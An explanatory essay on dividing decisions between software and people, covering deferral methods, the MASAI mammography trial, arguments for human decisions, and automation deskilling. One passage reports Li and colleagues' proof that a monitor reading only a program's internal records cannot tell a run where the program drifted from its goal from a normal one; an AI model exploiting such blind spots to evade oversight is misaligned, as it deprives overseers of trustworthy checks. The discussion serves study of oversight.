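A lender that wants to divide its applications between a program and people needs a rule for recognising the hard ones. The oldest such rule is the reject option. The engineer C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters, and analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The program estimates the probability of each possible answer and finds the most likely one. If the chance that this answer is wrong exceeds a threshold, the program gives no answer and a person takes over. The threshold equals the cost of handing the case over divided by the cost of an error.

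Suppose an error costs 1,000 and handing a loan to the officer costs 80: 30 for her time and an average of 50 for her mistakes. The threshold is 8 per cent. An applicant with a 6 per cent chance of default gets the loan automatically, and one with a 20 per cent chance goes to the officer.

Chow's rule doesn't account for how good the officer is at judging the particular case. For some applications, no one can predict the outcome much better than chance, so reviewing them wastes her time. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which the program learns from both the outcomes and the decision-maker's past decisions. The table shows how the two methods could differ for three invented kinds of applicant.

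| Applicant | Program right | Officer right | Reject option | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, long credit record | 98% | 96% | Program | Program |
| Seasonal income | 68% | 91% | Officer | Officer |
| New business with no accounts | 60% | 58% | Officer | Program |

For each past application, the training data must contain the facts in the file, the officer's decision and what the right decision turned out to be. In Madras and colleagues' version, the program has one part that predicts and another that gives a probability of deferring. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the combined mistakes of the program on the cases it keeps and the officer on the cases it defers. This makes the program more likely to defer seasonal workers' applications, because the officer was usually right about them. It also lets the predicting part focus on the applicants the program will keep.

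Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat deferral as one more possible answer. For a loan, the program scores three options: the applicant will repay, the applicant will default, or refer the file to a loan officer. On each past file, training raises the score of the true outcome. It also raises the score of "refer", but only if the officer judged that file correctly. After many files, "refer" scores highest for the kinds of application where the outcome is hard to predict from the file but the officer was usually right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this procedure arrives at the best rule, which is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the program to be right.

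The program can divide the files without information about why the officer is right. For example, she may do well with people who have recently changed jobs because she telephones their employers, and the program uses only the fact that she does well with them. But the method needs a good record of her past decisions on applications with known outcomes, which excludes those the lender refused. The rule is also specific to particular officers, so one fitted to experienced staff may send too many files to their replacements.

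### Workload and the difficulty of finding the best rule

These methods assume that the officer is equally accurate however many files she receives. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, drop this assumption. In their model, a program looks at a batch of cases, decides some and refers the rest to a person whose error rates rise with the number referred. Each case has a referral index, which is the expected loss if the program decides it minus the expected loss if the person does, given her workload and including a penalty for referral. They prove that, for any given number of referrals, referring the cases with the highest indices is best. The program then compares the total expected loss for each possible number of referrals and picks the number with the lowest total.

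Suppose that the lender has a busy month with 400 hard applications instead of 200. The algorithm errs on 32 per cent of hard files. The officer errs on 9 per cent if she gets 200, 15 per cent if she gets 300 and 25 per cent if she gets all 400. Sending her everything produces 100 errors. Sending her 200 produces 82 errors, 18 by her and 64 by the algorithm. Sending her 300 produces 77, 45 by her and 32 by the algorithm. The lender should therefore leave 100 hard files with the algorithm, even though it errs more often than she does.

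The researchers tested the policy on volunteers who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not under time pressure. One experiment measured how people's accuracy changed with workload. Another compared the policy with a "blind" one that used the same measurements but not the program's observations of each object, and the informed policy did significantly better. However, the blind policy is a fairly weak baseline, and the participants were following a decision rule supplied by the researchers, which is simpler than judging a loan application.

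A computer can easily sort cases by an index once someone has supplied the error rates, but learning a predictor and a referral rule together from data is much harder. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied the simplest kind of rule, which adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold. They proved that finding a predictor and a referral rule of this kind with low combined error is NP-hard, even when a perfect pair exists. In the worst cases, then, every known method takes a time that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Lenders can still use approximate methods and check whether the result beats the officer alone, but they usually cannot be sure that no better division exists.

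### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an algorithm could decide which mammograms need a second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden either to standard double reading or to reading guided by Transpara, a commercial program.

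The program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Radiologists saw the scores as they worked. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after finishing their own reading. Radiologists always made the final decision. In the terms of Raghu and colleagues, the set S was empty because the algorithm decided no examination alone. It only determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

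The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

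| | Guided by the algorithm | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers without calling back many more healthy women. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower in the guided group, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that guided reading was not more than 20 per cent worse, but they did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

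Triage explains why the radiologists had less work, but probably not why they found more cancers. Most women in the guided group had one reader instead of two, which by itself should not increase the number of cancers found. The more likely causes are the marks on the images and the scores, which Hernström and colleagues showed to radiologists to make them more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to call back women whose examinations the program had placed in roughly the top 1 per cent for risk, unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9 per cent of them.

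Other ways of using algorithms in screening have produced smaller gains in detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI's 29 per cent increase with the results of two other prospective studies. In one, a radiologist and an algorithm found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. In the other, single readers in Korea found 13.8 per cent more with an algorithm's support. The reviewers calculate a pooled figure but advise against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region already use AI.

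A bolder division would leave most women without a human reader. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway, in which the researchers proposed sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70 per cent but miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. Nobody has yet shown how it would work with patients waiting for a result.

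An algorithm can also direct extra effort to cases that people have already closed. Alto Adige's *Tumore del seno, Ia scopre le donne ad alto rischio* describes a Swedish trial in which a program re-examined the mammograms of 59,810 women whom screening had cleared and rated 7.6 per cent of them at high risk of a missed cancer. Among the 1,315 high-risk women who took part in the next stage, the offer of an MRI scan reduced late diagnoses from 26 to 5 per 1,000. MRI is too expensive to offer to everyone, and the budget B represents this kind of constraint.

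### Confident mistakes

The figure of 34 errors in the loan example assumes that the lender identifies every hard application. If its system misses a quarter of them, 50 of the 200 stay with the algorithm, which gets 16 of these wrong at its 32 per cent error rate. The officer gets 13.5 of the other 150 wrong on average. With the 16 errors on easy loans, the total is about 45, only slightly fewer than the officer's 50.

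Real misses may well be worse, because the missed files are not a random quarter of the hard ones. The system keeps a file when the program's estimate looks certain, so the hard files it keeps will tend to be those where the estimate looks certain but is wrong. The split makes more errors than the officer alone once the program errs on more than 41 per cent of the missed files. At 60 per cent, the total would be about 60 errors, ten more than the officer alone would make. The split would still save 850 readings, worth 25,500, so the lender might accept the ten extra errors if each cost 1,000, but not if each cost 5,000.

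Raghu and colleagues point out that neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so answers given with 95 per cent confidence may be right much less often. Mammography shows how many hard cases a score can miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past examinations, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening detected, but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, about one in eight of the screen-detected cancers and more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some interval cancers grow quickly after the scan, so a second reader could not have caught them all. A radiologist still looked at every examination in MASAI, a safeguard that the Norwegian proposal would remove for most women.

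A lender can look for confident mistakes by sending a random sample of easy applications to an officer. A 5 per cent sample would be 40 of the 800 and would cost 1,200. It would contain about one error if the algorithm's error rate on easy loans were still 2 per cent, and about four if the rate had risen to 10 per cent. One month's sample would therefore reveal only a large rise in the error rate, and the lender would need to combine several months' results to notice a smaller one.

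### Reviewers who see only hard cases

The officer's 9 per cent error rate on hard loans dates from when she read every kind of application. After the split, she reads only the files that the program could not settle. Kaza and colleagues assume, citing the limited time available, that the person ignores this and judges a referred case like any other. But an officer who reads referred files all day is unlikely to forget it. She may start to treat referral as evidence against the applicant and refuse more people who would have repaid. She also no longer sees the ordinary applications that helped her notice an odd one.

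MASAI shows that designers can make good use of this kind of influence. But neither it nor the eye-disease study gives much support to the claim that people stay accurate when they see only hard cases, because MASAI's radiologists continued to read examinations with every score and the eye-disease study used grades that doctors had already given. A lender could reduce the risk by mixing its sample of easy applications into the officer's pile without labelling them. This would also let it compare her decisions with the program's.

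### Populations that change

Triage needs up-to-date estimates of both the algorithm's and the human's error rates for each kind of case, which is more than the break-even rule requires. If a lender that has always served employees begins to lend to students, its referral rule may not flag the students' applications as hard cases, and the loan officers' record with employees would not show how well they judge students.

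The score's distribution can also shift. Transpara's suppliers had calibrated it to put roughly a tenth of examinations in each score group, but in Hernström and colleagues' trial only 7.2 per cent received a 10. With the cut-off fixed at 10, fewer women had a second reader than the calibration implied. A software update can also shift the scores. In the comparison of versions, a newer Transpara gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, with almost no change for interval cancers. A clinic that installed the update would probably benefit, but the update would change which women get a second reader even though the clinic's written rule stayed the same.

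### Different treatment of similar people

Any cut-off separates people who are nearly alike. With a threshold of 8 per cent, an applicant whose estimated chance of default is 7.9 per cent gets an answer in seconds, while one at 8.1 per cent waits for an officer. If the referral rule depends on workload, even the same application could go to an officer in a quiet week and to the program in a busy one. Kaza and colleagues also offer versions that keep the number of referrals constant, but whether an applicant is referred still depends on who else is in the batch.

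Defenders of triage can reply that using one procedure for everyone also treats people unequally. If the algorithm decides all the loans, the error rate is 32 per cent for applicants with hard files and 2 per cent for those with easy ones. Sending the hard files to the officer reduces the difference from 30 percentage points to 7. Having her decide every loan would reduce it to 5, but only because she makes more mistakes on easy files than the algorithm does.

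This reply depends on how officers treat the people referred to them. A program will often be least certain about groups that are scarce in its data, such as recent immigrants, and will refer more of them. If the officers are prejudiced against immigrants, referral exposes those applicants to unfair treatment. Madras and colleagues designed learning to defer partly with this problem in mind. They trained the program with a penalty for unequal error rates between groups, and in their experiments the combined system became more accurate, fairer or both, even when the decision-maker was biased. The penalty requires the organisation to record which group each person belongs to. Up to 35 per cent of the women MASAI aimed to reach had an immigrant background, but the trial did not record ethnicity, so its results cannot show whether the algorithm's division of the work served these women as well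 as others.

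## The case for keeping some decisions with people

The break-even rule and triage both assign a decision to the person or the algorithm, whichever is likely to make fewer or less serious mistakes. Some philosophers and lawyers reject this test because they think an organisation may owe the people it judges a decision made by a human, even if its staff make more mistakes than its program.

An agency that owes applicants a human role in its decisions could provide it in three ways. With a human decision, a person judges each case before anything takes effect. With a human appeal, the program decides and a person reconsiders the case if the applicant asks. With human authorship, people choose the rule and its purpose and answer for both, but no one has to look at individual cases. These options require different amounts of staff time. Officers need 250 hours to decide 3,000 applications at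 five minutes each. If 5 per cent of those applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, officers need 75 hours to hear the appeals. The time needed to write the rule does not depend on the number of applicants.

Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people shape even fully automated decisions by choosing what a program predicts, which data it learns from and which facts it considers. He therefore treats the dispute as one about when people take part, and in particular whether someone must step in after the program produces its answer.

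### Individual justice

One argument for keeping some decisions with people is based on individual justice, the idea that people deserve case-by-case assessment as unique individuals. Anyone who fixes a rule in advance has to list the facts that will count. The rule then treats everyone with the same listed facts alike, although no list can include everything that might matter about a person. An algorithm is such a rule, even if a computer learned it from data and it weighs thousands of facts. According to this argument, only someone free to consider facts outside the list can do individual justice, so an algorithm cannot, however accurate its predictions are.

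Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, criticises a standard measure in machine learning, under which a model is "individually fair" if it gives similar people similar outcomes. He argues that such a model can still be individually unjust because it generalises between people who share the same features. Two applicants with the same income and debts would get the same answer, even if one had borrowed to gamble and the other to pay for a parent's care.

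The legal scholar Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that the law's picture of a person has historically been credible because it came close to the actual individual, whereas predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in populations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. For example, instead of asking whether a loan applicant will keep her word, as an officer might, a program estimates how often people with similar financial data repay.

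Meehl's broken leg was an objection about accuracy, but the objection from individual justice would remain even if exceptions were too rare to affect the error rate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, describes an assessor who visited someone to see whether they qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. The assessor knew about the amputation, but the form had nowhere to record it. Individual justice therefore requires a person who is free to act on what the form leaves out.

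Many human decision-makers lack that freedom too. The same chapter observes that institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's discretion. They use formal rules, partly to make individual judgement less arbitrary. A loan officer who must refuse everyone above a debt limit does no more individual justice than software with the same limit. Unlike defenders of automation, however, the chapter stresses that bureaucracies usually let people see the grounds for a decision, challenge it and correct mistakes, and that an organisation can easily lose those protections when it replaces its clerks with software.

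Where officials have discretion, they use it inconsistently. Until 2005, federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq calls a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges' sentences rose sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. One study found that a defendant could get an extra six months because the case was assigned to a harsh judge. Huq grants that a disparity does not by itself prove an arrangement wrong. Still, a sentence that depends on which judge hears the case does not rest only on the facts of that case.

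Jason Collins makes the point more broadly in *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire published in Behavioral Scientist. It imagines a world in which algorithms have always made the decisions and organisations are just starting to use people. Collins applies to people the tests that critics set for algorithms: bias, transparency, consistency and performance. When pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their severity ratings had a correlation of only 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71 per cent. The argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that people pass these tests. It is weaker against individual justice as an ideal, because someone can accept that people often fall short of that ideal and still deny that a fixed rule could ever reach it.

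If an algorithm makes mistakes because facts are missing from the record, letting people appeal to a human might fix them with less work than having a human make every decision. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person made the effort to investigate. But Huq doubts that a right to human review would help overall, because people whom the program had correctly refused would appeal too, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

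In a hypothetical example, a lender's program refuses 100 applicants, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly. Half of each group appeals, and a loan officer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 20 per cent of the right ones. In 50 reviews, she corrects 8 errors and makes 8 new ones. If all 20 wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with the same half of the others, she corrects 16 errors and still makes only 8. Appeals are therefore more useful when people can tell that the program has made a mistake about them, and a lender can help by disclosing the facts the program used.

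Huq would rather spend the money on audits and better data, which correct the error for everyone. That is sensible for recurring errors, but it would not have helped Taylor while she waited for housing. Huq concedes that appeals can also show auditors where to look.

Huq accepts one limit on statistical evidence. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the actual colour, while the owner, who is out, knows only that blue is likely. Evidence like the owner's is enough for a prediction but not for holding someone responsible for a past act, because punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's, but this seems to overlook that someone who has behaved well has a strong interest in a procedure whose outcome depends on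 their conduct.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity begins with Kant's principle that no one may treat a person merely as a means. Its second premise is that an institution treats someone as an object if it settles something important in her life without engaging with her as a person who can explain herself. A program processes her data but cannot engage with her in this way, so an automated decision wrongs her even when it is correct.

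Solove and Matsumi cautiously support the premise about programs, writing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and might never be. Debates about oversight usually focus on whether a judge or doctor still exercises sound judgement when using AI. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks it matters just as much whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

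In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court relied on dignity to strike down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. Huq cites the ruling as an example of the Kantian idea in law. The ruling also shows that the idea applies well beyond automation, since the wrong was treating people as objects without rights, which a human commander's order would also have done.

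Huq mainly objects that a human decision may be more degrading than an algorithm's. Someone applying for welfare may have to watch a powerful stranger go through her failings and rank her in a few minutes. The stranger may dislike her, and the process may be public. A program is impersonal and does not judge her character. Some people could find that a relief, and surveys can help establish how many. He suspects that the wish to talk to a person is partly a habit that the next generation won't share.

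This shows that a human decision is not always more respectful. But most of what Huq describes is bad treatment by hurried officials, which an institution could improve without removing them. The part of the argument for human decisions that still holds is the claim to a hearing. An appeal can often provide one, while letting people who prefer an impersonal decision avoid facing a stranger.

Mercy is harder to provide this way. Huq notes that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right. That is true of any particular act of mercy, but a prisoner may still have a complaint if the state removes everyone who could show mercy.

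*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines the right in European data-protection law not to face certain decisions made solely by automated means. Adam-Prassl concludes that this right has failed on every ground given for it, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes that the law protect people's agency in other ways, either alongside a human in the loop or instead of one. His conclusion is about a legal right, so someone who believes in the underlying duty could accept his conclusion and ask for a better law.

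### Answerability

Anyone who exercises power over other people should be able to explain each decision to them and take the blame if it was wrong. A program can print an explanation, but nobody can sensibly blame or punish it. So, the argument goes, a person has to be responsible for each decision.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software tends to spread responsibility so thinly that no one seems to have made the decision. As an example of how badly automation can go wrong, it cites the British Post Office case, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years on evidence from flawed software.

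Collins disputes the premise that people can say why they made a decision. He describes P.S., a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. Researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which normally controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right. Asked to pick matching pictures, P.S. pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The left half had not received the image of the snow, so P.S. made up a reason for choosing the shovel, saying it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Collins thinks people often improvise ordinary explanations in much the same way.

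The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, points out that institutions require reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error, and that institutions don't expect an accurate report of anyone's thoughts. If a loan officer writes that she refused an applicant for missing three payments, an appeal panel can check whether the applicant missed them and whether that justifies a refusal, whatever the officer was thinking.

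But a program can meet that standard too, at least when it applies a simple rule. Huq also argues that the people who designed a program have already built their reasons into it, and that the state often acts without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, refuses most appeals without explanation. The refused applicant could still object that she can know the reasons for a rule without knowing which facts about her decided her case, and a lender has to give her both.

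Blame doesn't require a human decision in every case either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though no employee had written the chatbot's statement.

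Adding a human signature can even make it less clear who is responsible. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews and signs each draft. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. Li and colleagues warn that people in such positions can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they had too little evidence, time or power to control.

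The need for someone to answer for a decision is a clearer argument for letting applicants appeal to a person than for having a person make the original decision. Someone must be able to explain the result to the applicant and reverse it, and the organisation must accept liability. Having a person sign the decision does not meet these requirements unless that person has examined the case.

### Legitimate authority

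A legislature gives a parole board its power over prisoners. The legislature also chooses the board's members, or how they are appointed, and can hold them to account. Someone who holds power on another's behalf may not hand it to a third party without permission. If the board lets an algorithm decide without the legislature's permission, it hands over that power, and the decision lacks authority even if the board would have made the same one.

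Read literally, the premise about handing power on would rule out most of modern government, because legislatures rely on agencies and agencies rely on their staff. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the conditions under which American administrative law permits delegation. Congress has to guide an agency with an "intelligible principle". On questions of major importance, Congress must be extremely explicit that it is delegating the decision. The agency has to consider the whole record of evidence and give its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. People affected by a proposed rule can comment on it before it takes effect.

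These conditions suit people overseeing algorithms because they were designed for overseers who know less than the body they oversee. A judge who can't tell whether an agency set the right limit for a pollutant can still check whether it ignored evidence. How much freedom courts give agencies changes over time. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that courts had given agencies too much by deferring to their readings of the statutes they administer.

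A welfare office that uses a program could meet similar conditions without having an official decide every claim. Legislators would state the purpose of the benefit and allow automation, the office would publish the rule and take comments, and courts would check the reasons for each result. But the doctrines cover only the step from Congress to an agency, whose officials Congress can question, and not the further step from the agency to a program. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, and he calls his analysis preliminary. He also suggests that some matters, such as setting thresholds for critical risks, might be non-delegable unless people give the AI substantial instruction and oversight.

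Li and colleagues propose a general division in which people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's purposes and standards, while programs may take over execution, checking and routine decisions. Part of their case is a proof about two runs of a program that leave identical internal records, although the program has drifted from its goal in one of them. A monitor that reads only the record has to give the same result for both runs, so it is wrong about one. Similarly, a loan file can look complete whether its payslips are genuine or forged, and only a call to the employer would settle the question.

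The proof shows that some information has to come from outside the record, but Li and colleagues allow that the source could be a database as easily as a person. They argue separately that people must control the goal, because the systems they discuss exist to serve human purposes and the goals get their authority from the people or institutions entitled to set them. They present this as a normative argument, and it is convincing as one, but what it supports is human authorship of the goals. They require a final human signature on some judicial and medical decisions, but only where the governing rules demand an answerable person.

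Human authorship is demanding. The chapter on legitimacy distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first, programmers translate an existing policy into code. The officials who made the policy remain its authors, although programmers who fill gaps in a vague policy take over some of their authority. In the second, a program imitates past human decisions and can reproduce habits that nobody approved as policy. In the third, a program learns a rule from data on outcomes, and officials may have chosen only the outcome. To claim authorship of a learned rule, a lender has to find out what the rule does and decide whether it is willing to defend that rule.

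### Parole, a donated organ and a dismissal

Huq opposes a general right to a human decision, but would still leave some decisions to people. He would allow automation only for frequent decisions with enough past data, a measurable outcome and no ethical component. Instead of the general right, he suggests an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position more broadly, as a right to better decisions from people or machines. He excludes ethical questions because of what machines could do, and he wrote in 2020, before states planned to have AI draft contested rulings. The four arguments do not depend on the limits of machines, so they are worth testing on decisions where the algorithm might be very good.

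| Argument | Parole | Donated organ | Dismissal on a productivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Human appeal | Human appeal, before an organ arrives | Human decision |
| Dignity | Human decision | Human authorship | Human decision |
| Answerability | Human appeal | Human authorship | Human appeal |
| Legitimate authority | Human decision, unless the law allows delegation | Human authorship | Human authorship |

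Parole decisions combine a prediction with a judgement. Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* describes COMPAS, an American program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The rating reflects how people with a similar record tend to behave. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that such a score may not determine whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision.

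Huq sees no objection in principle to using group data for the prediction. Preferring people can also do harm. He cites a study of domestic-violence arraignments, which estimated that moving the decision from judges to an algorithm could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent. Anyone who still wants judges to decide has to justify that to the victims of the additional offences. Several studies have also found that probation officers made risk predictions less accurate when they overrode the formula.

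Legislators can decide in advance how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. A risk score with a human appeal may then be enough. The appeal would cover verifiable facts outside the record, such as an illness that has left the prisoner unable to walk. But if the law requires the parole board to decide whether a prisoner has changed, or has served long enough, the board has to judge him and not only his risk. It also needs the power to show mercy.

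Making an exception to give one patient a donated heart takes it from another. If a doctor could move someone up the list after hearing her story, the patients whose stories the doctor never heard would have a stronger complaint about individual justice than a patient who was refused an exception. It would also be hard to argue that having doctors compare at the bedside who deserves to live is more dignified than using a published ranking.

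Suppose a transplant service ranks patients by urgency, expected years of life gained and time on the list. People have to decide how many expected years should outweigh a year of waiting, because no accuracy figure can settle that. Every patient has a stake in the choice, so there is a strong case for public comment of the kind Caputo describes. Patients also need a way to correct their records before an organ arrives, because nobody can reverse a transplant on appeal. A surgeon should still confirm that the organ suits the recipient, but this factual check doesn't entitle the surgeon to pick someone they consider more deserving.

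Dismissal for low productivity blames an employee for something she did or failed to do, so Huq's screensaver example is relevant. A warehouse score that counts the parcels she packed depends on her conduct, though it may not account for a broken scanner or the hours she spent training a colleague. A score lowered because people with her work history tend to slow down gives only a probability, and working harder might not change it. Huq reports a related criticism of programs that evaluate teachers, that nobody has a well-defined measure of what a teacher contributes.

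Legitimate authority adds little here, since a company's owners can authorise managers to use software. The chapter on legitimacy notes that the law often lets private firms make even arbitrary decisions, but argues that high stakes oblige them to justify their methods to the people affected. An appeal would give the employee an explanation and a chance of getting her job back, but she might go months without wages while she waited. That is a reason for a manager to decide before she is dismissed, provided the manager knows what the score measures, hears her account and can keep her on without having to defend the exception. If the company has to cut 50 jobs because it is closing a depot, no employee is being blamed, so a published rule and a chance to correct the record would be enough, much as they are for the transplant list.

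## The case for testing the whole arrangement instead of fixing a division

A manager who reviews a dismissal, an officer who decides the hard loans and a board that judges a prisoner protect people only if they do those jobs well. The break-even rule and triage estimate their performance from past records. But those records come from people doing the whole job, and several engineers, psychologists and legal scholars argue that automating part of a job changes how people do the rest. In their view, an organisation cannot work out the best division from the separate strengths of its staff and software. It has to test whole arrangements of person, algorithm and procedure, and keep the one that produces the best decisions.

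In the loan example, triage cut the errors per 1,000 applications from the officer's 50 to 34, assuming she would still misjudge only 9 per cent of the 200 hard ones. If losing the ordinary files raised her error rate on the hard ones to 17 per cent, she would make 34 mistakes, and the algorithm's 16 on the easy loans would bring the total back to 50.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. It deals mainly with industrial plants where automatic controls handle normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the controls and stepping in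 when they fail.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

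Meanwhile, the operator loses practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their staff had acquired under manual control, which the next generation of operators would never have had.

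The operator then has to step in when the case is hardest. If the controls have failed, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but in an emergency there may not be time for that.

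Bainbridge also concluded that an operator has "an impossible task" if he must check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than he does. If the computer considers more factors than he can, and does so faster, he can only judge whether its answers look acceptable. But if his judgement was too poor for the original task, it is a poor guide to what is acceptable.

Not all of this carries over to a loan office, where an officer usually has minutes or days to decide and no industrial process to keep stable. The problems of attention and lost practice do carry over, since she may read hundreds of similar files and a new officer may never have decided an ordinary loan. The impossible task of checking a program that judges better than the checker is a problem mainly for a reviewer who sees only what the program saw. An officer who can telephone an employer can get information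 the program lacks, so she can catch some of its mistakes even if it weighs the file better than she does.

Designers knew about some of these dangers long before 1983. The 1951 report that contained Fitts's lists urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill. Bainbridge objected to the lists because assigning each task to the person or the computer, whichever does it best, ignores how the two fit together and how the person stays skilled and motivated.

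### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using a program in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then worked with the program on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

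Before the program was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program, so something else could have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with the program, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the program's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the first. If the program helps and the patients were alike, the rate should have been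 higher, which suggests that the mix of patients or the workload explains part of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for doctors to lose knowledge built up over thousands of examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, a habit that could be easier to reverse.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The pilots' manual skills held up better than Bainbridge predicted, but the results support her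 prediction about cognitive skills, and a loan officer's skills are almost all cognitive.

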